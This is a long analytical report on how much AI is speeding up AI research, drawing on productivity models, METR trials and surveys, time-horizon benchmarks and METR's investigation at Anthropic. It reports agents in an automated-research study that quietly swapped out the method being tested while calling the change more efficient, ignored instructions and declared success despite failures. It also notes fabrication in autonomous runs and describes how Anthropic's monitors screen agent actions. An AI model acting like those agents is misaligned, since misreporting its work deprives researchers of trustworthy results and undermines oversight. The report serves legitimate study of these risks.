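If researchers produce eight times as much code, their productivity uplift is nearly the same whether code substitutes well for other work or other work is the bottleneck. If code substitutes well, researchers will spend most of the day coding, so they can reach eight times the output with a fairly small speedup per hour, and that speedup applies to work that matters a lot. If other work is the bottleneck, researchers will cut back on coding, and each remaining hour has to yield 23 times as much code to reach the same total, but this much larger speedup applies to work that matters less.

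However, this is a coincidence of the number eight. For values of σ near one, Kwa shows that raising σ by one changes the natural logarithm of the uplift by about

¼ × [(ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*]

The bracket is zero when ln *M* is 2, or when *M* is *e*², about 7.4. The whole expression is 0.02 when *M* is 8 and 0.86 when *M* is 45, so at 45 the result is about forty times as sensitive to a constant that nobody has measured.

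The 45-fold figure could therefore mean anything from an uplift below four to one above twelve. Some evidence favors the lower end. Anthropic says that human review of code became a bottleneck as the volume grew, and that staff now have far more ideas and tools than they can pursue. Both suggest that code and other work are complements. But the low estimate implies that researchers spend 4% of their time coding and that each hour of coding is about 550 times as productive as in 2024. Kwa dismissed a similar result for the eightfold figure, 3.5% of time at σ = 0.3, as implausibly low. Such a low share is more plausible if reading and directing an agent's work no longer count as coding.

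The result depends heavily on β, the share of their time that researchers spent coding. If that share had been 30% instead of half, the Cobb-Douglas estimate for eight times the code would be 1.9, and at 70% it would be 4.3. Kwa says he is substantially uncertain about the share and that a fuller analysis should vary it.

### Reasons to discount the extra code

Kwa's equations count every new line as equal to an old one, and this is the weakest part of the argument.

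He first relaxes the assumption by splitting code into low-stakes and high-stakes work, with AI speeding up high-stakes work much less. If researchers used to divide their coding time equally between the two, eight times the code could come from a 23-fold speedup on low-stakes code and a 2.8-fold speedup on high-stakes code. The uplift then falls to 2.5, and it stays between 2.3 and 2.7 across the mixtures he finds plausible.

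AI may also write more lines of code to do the same job. In a 2025 METR trial, open-source developers could use AI on some tasks but not on others. The ten developers who completed both kinds added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa takes 1.83 as the central value and lowers the real increase in output per person at Anthropic from 8 times the baseline to 4.4, which reduces the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1. He doubts that verbosity explains much more than this. Claude was already writing most of the code when output per person was 2.5 times the baseline, so the later rise to 8 cannot come mainly from the switch to AI-written code.

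Some of the code does something new but hardly worth doing. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming all the dependencies between a project's tasks and completely reworking a project's statistics for one sanity check. His colleague Tom Cunningham calls these "Cadillac tasks", luxuries that people take on only because they now take much less work. Anthropic's own report contains a borderline case. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic presents them as work that would not have happened otherwise, so they were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

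Kwa argues that such code still has a minimum value. If AI makes someone 25 times faster at a trivial task, and that person chooses the task over ordinary work, then code that would have taken an hour to write by hand must be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as an hour of ordinary work. This holds only if people choose sensibly. Writing code with an agent can be fun, and an employer's policies can encourage it, so researchers may spend more time on it than their research needs. Kwa expects this problem to grow as AI speeds up coding.

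He ends up with a central estimate of about a 2.5-fold uplift from coding agents alone. The uplift could be higher if AI also helps with the other half of the job. A 1.3-fold speedup there would raise the simple estimate from 2.8 to 3.2.

Nate Rush, a METR colleague who worked on its productivity trials, agrees that a twofold uplift is plausible but thinks Kwa draws too much from one metric. Early in RSI, he wrote, "no single metric is going to tell us what's going on fully". Rush estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic has closer to 2.5 times as much real code, which lowers the Cobb-Douglas estimate to 1.6. He is also more suspicious of the denominator, because an average per contributor depends on who counts as a contributor.

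Rush's objection is strong against the eightfold figure, because ordinary discounts push the uplift below two. It is weaker against the 45-fold figure. Dividing 45 by the same factor of three leaves 15 times as much real code and an uplift of 3.2 to 4.7, depending on σ. In the Cobb-Douglas model, the uplift falls below two only if more than nine-tenths of the new volume is padding. That is conceivable if the prospectus counts generated code that nobody keeps, and a team producing this much code may no longer have time to read it all.

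### Trials of AI tools

A randomized trial avoids the conversion problem by measuring how long people take to finish the same kind of work with and without AI. METR's 2025 trial did this with experienced open-source developers, using data from February to June. AI tools slowed the developers down by 20%, though they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

That result is now out of date. It concerns models like Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Kwa attributes part of the slowdown to inexperience with AI, which hardly applies to Anthropic's staff in 2026. The gap between how fast people thought they worked and their measured speed is still relevant, because it gives a reason to distrust any survey in which people rate their own speed.

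METR began a new trial in August 2025 with more developers and the latest tools. By February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues had concluded in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the trial's data were an unreliable guide to AI's current effect on productivity. Many more developers than before refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably changed who volunteered. Some participants ran several agents at once, which made the time spent on each task hard to define.

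Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did take part also told METR that they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed the tasks on which AI would have helped most, and probably many of the heaviest users too, so METR regards its estimate of the speedup as a likely lower bound. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that the newer models materially speed developers up. Developers' refusal to work without AI is some evidence of this, but it shows only that they like working with AI, and the participants in the first trial also thought it was helping.

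METR's November 2026 pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, avoided the refusals by giving every participant AI. Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each had eight hours of active working time to get the fastest possible run from the same fine-tuning script, a program that gives a model further training. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup.

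This is the gain from one model to another, so the total gain over working without AI could be much larger. For the feedback loop, the difference between models matters more. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index has to add about 15% to research effort. A 1.8-fold gain would meet that condition only if Fable 5 were no more than about four points ahead of Opus 4.6. Even then, the task favors AI because it has a fixed goal and a score that a computer can check, and the participants did not have to decide what was worth optimizing.

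### What workers say about their own output

Surveys cover a wider range of work than trials but rely on people's judgment. METR surveyed 349 technical workers about the AI tools of early 2026 and asked separately about speed and value, defining value as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable". The median reported gain was threefold in speed but only 1.4- to 2-fold in value. This gap is what one would expect if much of the extra output consists of Cadillac tasks.

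Anthropic's staff reported larger gains. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical document released with the model, gives a self-reported gain of roughly fourfold. Anthropic's June report describes a March poll in which 130 employees from across its research teams compared their output using the model with what they would have produced without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The question specified the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. This should exclude most Cadillac tasks, which makes the high figure more interesting. Anthropic still thinks the true uplift was somewhat lower, partly because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition.

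The two surveys disagree by a factor of two or more. Anthropic's respondents had a stronger model and were probably better at using it, since they work at the company that makes it. They also have reasons to think well of it. Neither survey compares the answers with measured output, so the gap could reflect a real difference in productivity or a difference in optimism.

Anthropic also used a staff survey in its February risk report, this time to argue that catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. In May, METR criticized the survey's small sample and coarse questions. METR also noted that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative and had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. It recommended that the company report indicators that would give earlier warning.

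One miscounted answer can matter because these surveys can be tiny. For the system card of Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model that the risk report covered, Anthropic asked 16 people to estimate their productivity gain. The answers ranged from 30% to 700%, with a mean of 152%. The single answer of 700% contributed 44 percentage points to that mean.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, though on other grounds, including its own tests of the model.

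### From researcher uplift to overall speedup

To convert researcher uplift into overall speedup, which also depends on compute, Kwa uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research:

overall speedup = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in compute)^0.45

With compute fixed, doubling the pace requires an uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5. The table applies the formula to the estimates above.

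| Evidence | Researcher uplift | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, gain in value | 1.4–2 | 1.2–1.5 |
| Eight times the code, with Rush's discounts | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Eight times the code, taken at face value | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| Anthropic's poll of 130 staff | 4 | 2.1 |
| 45 times the code, taken at face value | 3.7–12.2 | 2.0–4.0 |

The exponent matters as much as the uplift. Cunningham and colleagues attribute one third of costs to salaries. If the exponent equaled that share, doubling the pace would take an eightfold uplift.

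The estimate in the last row is probably too high. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal data on the pace of progress, from which Cotra infers the uplift that pace would require. It put AI's contribution to the acceleration at about 1.8 times, which is below the low end of the range for 45 times the code. METR's figure is uncertain, but the simplest explanation is that much of the new code adds little to research.

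The conversion also shows how two estimates that seem to conflict can both be right. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the pace of the company's AI progress. In April, the Mythos Preview system card put the effect "well short" of that, while Kwa argued from the eightfold rise in code that uplift was probably above two. An uplift of 2.5, however, gives a speedup of only 1.7.

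By autumn Anthropic had changed its position. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10 filing in which the company says it has met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The filing is therefore weaker evidence of a measured doubling than it may seem. But Anthropic could also have been late to notice a doubling. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the threshold.

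The threshold counts only acceleration from AI, and Kwa warns that research could speed up much more before reaching it. Compute was tripling every year when he wrote. By Greenblatt's formula, an eightfold increase in compute over two years and an uplift of just over 3.5 would make research about five times as fast, with AI accounting for only a factor of two.

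## How much research AI can do without people

The productivity figures for Anthropic's staff measure how much people get done with AI, not how much research AI could do without them. The claim that AI could run the research alone by the end of 2028 depends on the latter. Even a small research project involves choosing a question, designing an experiment, running it, judging the result and deciding what to do next. Current systems are strongest at running experiments, which is also the easiest step to test, and weakest at choosing questions, where there is little evidence.

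### How long a task AI can complete

The best-known measure of unaided AI work is the time horizon. METR hires skilled people to attempt most of its tasks and records how long they take. The tasks, of which there are more than a hundred, come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the fitted success rate is 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks rather than how long agents work on them. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than a person would.

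| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | About 4 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Early 2025 | About 1.5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Early 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | Spring 2026 | At least 16 hours |

Anthropic estimates that the time horizon now doubles every four months, compared with every seven months before. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, puts the doubling time for recent models at about three and a half months. Both agree that progress sped up around 2024, but whether it has kept accelerating is less clear. The horizon grew about 22-fold in a year between the first and second models in the table, and eightfold between the second and third. Three models are too few to establish a slowdown, but they don't support continued acceleration either.

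Readers of the forum post also noticed that horizons at an 80% success rate seemed to have returned to a slower trend after OpenAI's o3 model, although the 50% and 80% figures had previously risen together. Some suspected that the newest 50% estimates were noisy. METR describes the two trends as very similar. A difference between them would matter for unsupervised research, because an agent that fails half the time needs someone to catch its failures.

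The test has also nearly run out of hard tasks. When METR added Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a blog analysis of the same model, extrapolates a horizon of 87 hours from earlier results. It also reports, from Anthropic's system card, that the model completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours. Two successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 10% to 99%. METR's May list had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, and companies have released stronger models since.

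Even if the 16-hour figure were reliable, it would not mean that AI can do two days of a researcher's job. METR's tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a computer can check. The people METR timed had little background in each task, much like new hires, so an experienced employee might have finished sooner. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole. METR's *Notes* give an example from March 2026 in which the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of recent agents' code changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests.

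### Running and designing experiments

Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and that real training runs would not speed up by as much. Still, the comparison with people on the same task is hard to dispute, and it shows that AI is already better than people at this kind of experiment once someone has set the goal and the scoring.

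AI's ability to design experiments is harder to test, because a good design depends on what the researcher wants to learn. Anthropic's most informative test, published in April 2026, used an open problem in AI safety, which is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score ran from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap, while a group of Claude agents closed 97%. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric.

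The agents worked for 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour. If the two researchers worked ordinary weeks, the agents had about ten times as many hours. The comparison is still fair, because a company can easily buy more agent hours but cannot easily hire ten times as many researchers. However, the result depends on the budget. Agents might be the better choice for the first $1,000 of work and people for the last $100,000, if people keep finding improvements after the agents run out of ideas. METR has been working on this problem. In April 2026, it sorted the contributions to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, into those from people and those from agents. In July, Tom Cunningham surveyed ways to compare agents with people as spending rises.

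A more serious limitation is that the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents had found an excellent solution to the problem as scored, but that problem was an imperfect substitute for the one Anthropic cared about. Noticing such a mismatch is part of judging a result.

### Judging a result and deciding what to do next

Anthropic tested how well models choose the next step in real research. It picked 129 moments between January and March 2026 when its researchers took a detour while using Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared the model's suggestion with what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, won 51% of the comparisons.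 Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

The 64% does not mean that Claude has better research judgment than Anthropic's staff. A person had chosen badly in every one of these moments, so even a mediocre alternative would often have looked better. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If both rates applied to Mythos Preview, it would beat the researchers overall only if more than two-thirds of their decisions were bad, which seems unlikely at a successful laboratory.

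The improvement between models is more informative than any single model's score, because every model faced the same moments. The improvement is about 17 more wins out of 129. The margin of error on the 64% is about eight points either way, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Using Claude as the judge is another weakness, because it may prefer suggestions from models that share its habits, and newer models may simply have become better at writing plans that sound sensible to it.

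Anthropic has similar evidence from complete coding sessions. On the most open-ended tasks, Claude's success rate rose 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Again, a Claude model judged success, and the mix of tasks may have changed as staff learned what to delegate.

### Choosing the question

People still make most of the decisions about what to work on. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. People with more expertise in the subject got more work out of Claude per instruction. The sample covers users in many occupations, so it is only indirect evidence about AI research. But OpenAI describes the same division of labor in its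 own research. Its AI "research intern" can handle tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

This pattern shows what people let AI do, which may be less than it could do. A few tests measure ability directly. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, and in some cases outperformed human experts. Ranking two finished proposals is easier than thinking of a good one, but a system that could do it reliably would help researchers avoid many failed experiments.

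Anthropic also questions how much this last step matters. Ideas that change the field, such as the Transformer architecture, arrive years apart. Most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which Claude does well. Even if Claude never becomes good at choosing problems, each researcher can direct far more work. This is a good argument that AI will speed up research, but it does not show that AI could do it without researchers. Anthropic's staff already have more ideas and tools than they can use, and someone has to choose among them.

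### Attempts at whole projects

Tests of single steps can miss the mistakes that build up over a project. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, tried to automate four machine-learning papers from idea to final text, and three of the four attempts failed. Six agents running Gemini 2.5 Pro handled the ideas, hypotheses, plans and evaluations. Claude Code, with Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, wrote and ran the programs and drafted the papers.

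An agent can finish a task and still ruin the research. In one project, the plan was to combine a model of an environment with a new way of searching for good actions. Training hit a time limit after completing only 1% of its steps. The agent replaced the new search method with a simpler, standard one instead of fixing the cause, so the program no longer tested the original idea. It described the replacement as vastly more efficient and in line with cutting-edge research. In other cases, agents ignored instructions and used outdated software that was common in their training data, or declared success despite obvious failures.

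The fourth project led to a paper on why a plausible method for detecting attempts to bypass a model's safeguards does not work. Agents4Science 2025, an experimental conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted 48 of 254 submissions, including this one. Trehan and Chopra credited AI with at least 95% of the experimental design, execution and writing. But people stepped in where judgment was needed, and the paper might not have existed without them. They defined the initial search space, asked researchers who had written earlier papers which ideas were worth pursuing, stopped most of the failing experiments and toned down exaggerated claims in the draft.

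These models date from 2025 and are well behind the current ones, so the failure rate of three in four is out of date, though the kinds of failure may not be. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (August 2026) examined 800 autonomous runs, in which eight combinations of model and surrounding software each attempted 100 tasks from seven fields. It sorted the failures into 45 patterns and found the core ones in all eight systems. Fabrication rates varied widely between systems, which suggests that developers can reduce them, but the shared patterns look harder to remove. The catalog does not show how often the agents succeeded, and an AI did the labeling, which was checked against human experts on 50 of the runs.

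### Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of the work

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that Claude "leads" 26% of AI research and development across the company. The estimate appears in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company allocates its compute. Anthropic will publish these measures regularly, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026).

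A Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then rated the degree of automation on Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt and people only supervise.

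As of August, Claude led 26% of the measured work and at least collaborated on more than 90%, but did none of it with full autonomy. In February, it had led less than 1%.

The fast rise partly reflects how the scale works. If many tasks were just below the line between "collaborates" and "leads", a modest improvement in the models could have moved many of them across it at once. The use of Claude as the rater is also a reason for doubt, but if Anthropic used the same rater for both months, a constant bias could not easily turn a flat trend into a rise from under 1% to 26%. In a 2025 survey, Anthropic staff said they could "fully delegate" between 0% and 20% of their work, so the newer estimate is broadly consistent with what people had begun to report.

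The 26% is best read as a measure of delegation. Claude can lead a task after a person writes the high-level prompt, so people may still be choosing every question. The tasks that staff have not yet handed over are probably the ones AI does worst, so the rise from 1% to 26% is a poor basis for predicting 100% in 2027.

The growing share of OpenAI's research compute going to internal coding agents raises a similar problem. It rose a hundredfold in six months, so it must have started at 1% or less and doubled about every 27 days. Emberson finds nearly the same pace in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, which values researchers' agent use at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Use on this scale is good evidence that researchers find the agents helpful. But both figures measure what goes into the research, and they would rise just as fast if agents needed many attempts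 at each task as if they had learned to work alone for longer.

### Checkable problems and research judgment

In most of these tests, AI does best where a computer can check the answer. The feedback loop needs narrow capabilities rather than broad ones, so with such uneven abilities, AI could become very good at improving AI while remaining a mediocre lawyer or manager.

AI's abilities are also uneven within AI research. Cunningham and colleagues consider the possibility that AI will advance quickly at some kinds of optimization but not at every kind of algorithmic improvement. A program can time a piece of training code in seconds, but no program can quickly determine whether a new training method will still work on a model a hundred times as large, or whether a model that behaves well in tests will behave well elsewhere. If progress depends on answering such questions, skill at narrow tasks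 will not be enough even for recursive self-improvement.

A commenter in the online discussion *Sparks of RSI?* suggests why the boundary could move. The commenter thinks reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is the only current method that gives language models a wide variety of deep skills. Setting up that training is itself routine AI research. If AI automated the setup, it could keep adding new skills to its successors, including skills useful for research. This could work for any skill that can be checked reliably. But the only obvious way to check the choice of research questions is to wait and see which projects succeed, which takes months and gives few examples to learn from.

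AI's most impressive success on checkable problems is in mathematics, where it has proved major theorems, including the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. People disagree about whether this is evidence of research judgment.

There is a strong case that mathematical research requires taste, which means judging which intermediate results are worth attempting and when to abandon an approach. Nobody can find a long proof by trying every possible step, and an automatic checker that confirms finished proofs is of little help in choosing the steps, because it cannot rank two unfinished arguments. Even with this judgment, the best mathematicians have worked for more than a century without proving the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic suggests that taste may be another ability that AI lacks for a time and then acquires, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny.

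The opposing case is that mathematicians had already chosen the question, stated it exactly and agreed that it mattered, work that still has to be done in AI research. A failed attempt at a proof uses some inference compute, and a successful one is unmistakable. An AI experiment can be expensive, and its result can be noisy or true only of small models, as Anthropic's supervision project shows. Trehan and Chopra quote two mathematicians, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who worked on problems posed by Paul Erdős with GPT-5 Pro. The mathematicians found that models were often "overly confident in the power of existing methods" and thought this unsurprising, since published mathematics rarely explains why an obvious strategy fails. AI papers have the same gap, though a company could fill it from its own records of failed experiments.

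The proofs are strong evidence against the view that AI cannot make good decisions over a long piece of work. They also weaken the remark about GPT-5 Pro, because later models evidently went beyond existing methods. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI can recognize a question worth asking. The important question for RSI is therefore how much of AI research people can restate as problems with an easy and reliable check. Such a check already exists for making code faster, but the supervision project shows how a check can look reliable and still mislead.

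### Measuring automation directly

Chan and colleagues argue that benchmarks can show AI's progress toward automating research without showing how much remains. Most benchmarks cover software engineering, while real research has vaguer goals and slower feedback. The researchers propose 14 metrics meant to compensate for one another's weaknesses. The following five are the most relevant to whether AI can do research without people.

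| Metric | What it records | What would point to more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison trials | Results on the same tasks from AI alone, people alone, and both together | AI alone does best |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in setting research agendas and approving training runs and releases | AI takes a larger part |
| Researchers' time | Hours that people spend on each research activity | People move from doing the work to checking it |
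| Capital share | Compute as a percentage of research spending | The percentage rises |
| Permission lists | Actions that AI may take with and without human approval | AI may take significant actions alone |

The comparison trials come closest to answering the question. If a team of people and AI still beats AI alone, the people are contributing something, and repeating the trial with each new model would show whether their contribution is shrinking. Anthropic compared agents with people in its supervision project but reported no result for a mixed team. Such trials are expensive, and the results depend on how skilled the people are and which tasks are chosen. Capital share is much easier to calculate but harder to interpret, because it also rises when a company buys more chips for reasons unrelated to automation.

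Companies have begun to publish some data on AI's role in their research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) lists Anthropic's figures on productivity, oversight, resources and AI's role in development. OpenAI's figures include the pace of experiments and how often people must intervene in tasks of different lengths. Neither company has proposed a level at which any of these figures would lead it to limit automation, and Chan and colleagues do not propose one either.

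Without such a level, a company can keep handing over work until people supervise in name only. Much of the supervision at Anthropic already appears to be automatic. According to company figures reported by IT之家, Anthropic's agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and a monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 before the agents could act. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, of which about 50 reach a person. Whether that is enough depends on how many serious errors are in the other transcripts. Another metric from Chan and colleagues would help to estimate this by measuring the share of AI-produced work that later turns out to have defects, broken down by how closely people had reviewed it.

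## METR's investigation of research speed at Anthropic

Code counts, staff surveys and delegated tasks describe how Anthropic does its research. On November 5, 2026, METR published an estimate of how fast that research is improving the company's models, and how much of that speed comes from AI. It concluded that the models' capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, considers the finding the biggest update about AI risk in a couple of years. Much of the argument since has been about how far to trust it, because Anthropic did not let METR publish most of the evidence.

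### What METR could see

The investigation ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied the company's data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

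*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR calling the access Anthropic gave it "unprecedented". This access included measurements of pretraining and reinforcement learning, the compute used for each, benchmark scores for unreleased models, Anthropic's own analyses of AI speedup, and forecasts for a future model. But Anthropic could turn down individual requests, as *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves, so it relied on Anthropic's records of their performance.

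METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted information.

Midway through the investigation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion about it. The check had little to do with the pace of progress, but dropping it shows that Anthropic could narrow the investigation while it was under way. METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

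### How benchmark scores become a pace of progress

The main measurement that METR could publish uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's index places every model and every benchmark on a single scale. Each model has a capability *C*, each benchmark has a difficulty *D*, and the model's expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

where *a* is a constant for how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. An analyst enters all the recorded scores and a program finds the capabilities, difficulties and constants that fit them best. Two models need not have taken the same tests, as long as other models link the tests they did take. The index can therefore compare a model from early 2024 with one from late 2026, although hardly any benchmark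 is informative about both.

The method becomes fragile when models approach a perfect score. Going from 98% to 99% on a benchmark raises the estimated capability about 18 times as much as going from 50% to 51%, so a few questions with wrong answer keys can distort the result. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes this a concern for the newest models, the ones that matter most to the estimate.

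The pace of progress is the slope of a line through the models' scores over time. For unreleased models, METR could use the date when most Anthropic employees gained access. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a pseudonymous post that redraws METR's graph in several ways, puts the recent slope at about 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the earlier slope, Anthropic's models used to gain about 15 points a year and now gain in one year roughly what used to take two.

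Because the index rises with the logarithm of effective compute, doubling its slope squares the factor by which effective compute grows each year. If it used to grow tenfold, it now grows a hundredfold. But self-sustaining acceleration would require the slope to keep increasing, not just to rise once, and a year of data on so few models can hardly show that.

### A steeper line or a single jump

METR's central AECI estimate is 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the same benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR based its overall judgment of "around twice" partly on evidence it could not publish, and it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

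| Analysis | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1–2.9 |
| METR, with all developers' models | 1.4 |
| Earlier estimate, before the latest internal models, reported by Mowshowitz | About 1.7 |
| dprkay, with a jump at Claude Mythos Preview | 1.63 |
| dprkay, with a jump and a ten-week delay | 1.69 |

The last two rows address whether the apparent acceleration could be a one-time jump from Mythos Preview, which was much better than the models before it. If scores jumped once and progress then continued at the old rate, a straight line through the points would still look steeper. Such a jump might not happen again, so it would be weak evidence of a feedback loop. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could have explained the data this way, but thinks the unreleased models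 rule it out. The redrawn graphs largely support his view. When dprkay allows for a jump, the later slope is still more than 1.6 times the earlier one, so the jump accounts for only about 30% of the acceleration.

The speedup may still have been smaller at first. dprkay suspects that the pace really is about double the old pace now, but was closer to 1.5 times for much of 2026. Researchers need time to learn to use a better model, and their discoveries take time to reach the next model.

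The estimate of 1.4 for all developers is harder to explain. Bot Mutiny reports two interpretations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case 1.9 overstates the change. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case 1.4 is the less reliable figure for Anthropic.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread of short posts that includes a response to METR's findings, offers a third explanation. The slope of the industry's best ECI scores roughly doubled in the second half of 2024, around the time OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before they answer. The change came almost entirely from OpenAI. Anthropic's slope also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. On this account, both companies benefited from the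 same training method, but Anthropic did so about a year later. That would help explain the 1.4, because METR's baseline begins in March 2024 and, for the industry as a whole, already includes many months of OpenAI's faster progress.

Anthropic had already released a reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so if this explanation is right, the late change must have come from doing much more reasoning training, not from starting it. That is plausible, and the explanation is the most serious alternative to AI-driven acceleration, because people discovered the method when AI agents contributed little to research.

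### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. It also thinks other factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. Both can be true because progress can speed up for one reason and stay fast for another. For example, a new training method might bring quick gains, and as those taper off, AI might keep progress fast by making researchers more productive.

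METR and nostalgebraist could therefore agree about 2025 and disagree about 2026. Deciding between them requires knowing how fast Anthropic would now be progressing without AI help, which can't be determined from the slope alone. OpenAI's line stayed steep after 2024 with little help from agents, at least at first, so a training method can evidently sustain a faster pace for some time.

METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, which matters because buying more chips is the simplest way to speed up progress. But dprkay wonders whether the statement covers only the change in slope. Mythos Preview could have been on the usual trend for training compute while Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were below it, which would make Mythos Preview's lead look like faster progress.

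Hiring is another possible explanation. Two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mention it, and one considers it the biggest factor. dprkay guesses that the number of capabilities researchers grows 1.5- to 2-fold a year. But steady hiring already contributed to the earlier pace, so hiring could explain the change only if Anthropic began hiring faster or hiring better people. A third researcher preferred a different explanation. Anthropic redacted it, but METR's placeholder describes it as a "non-AI factor".

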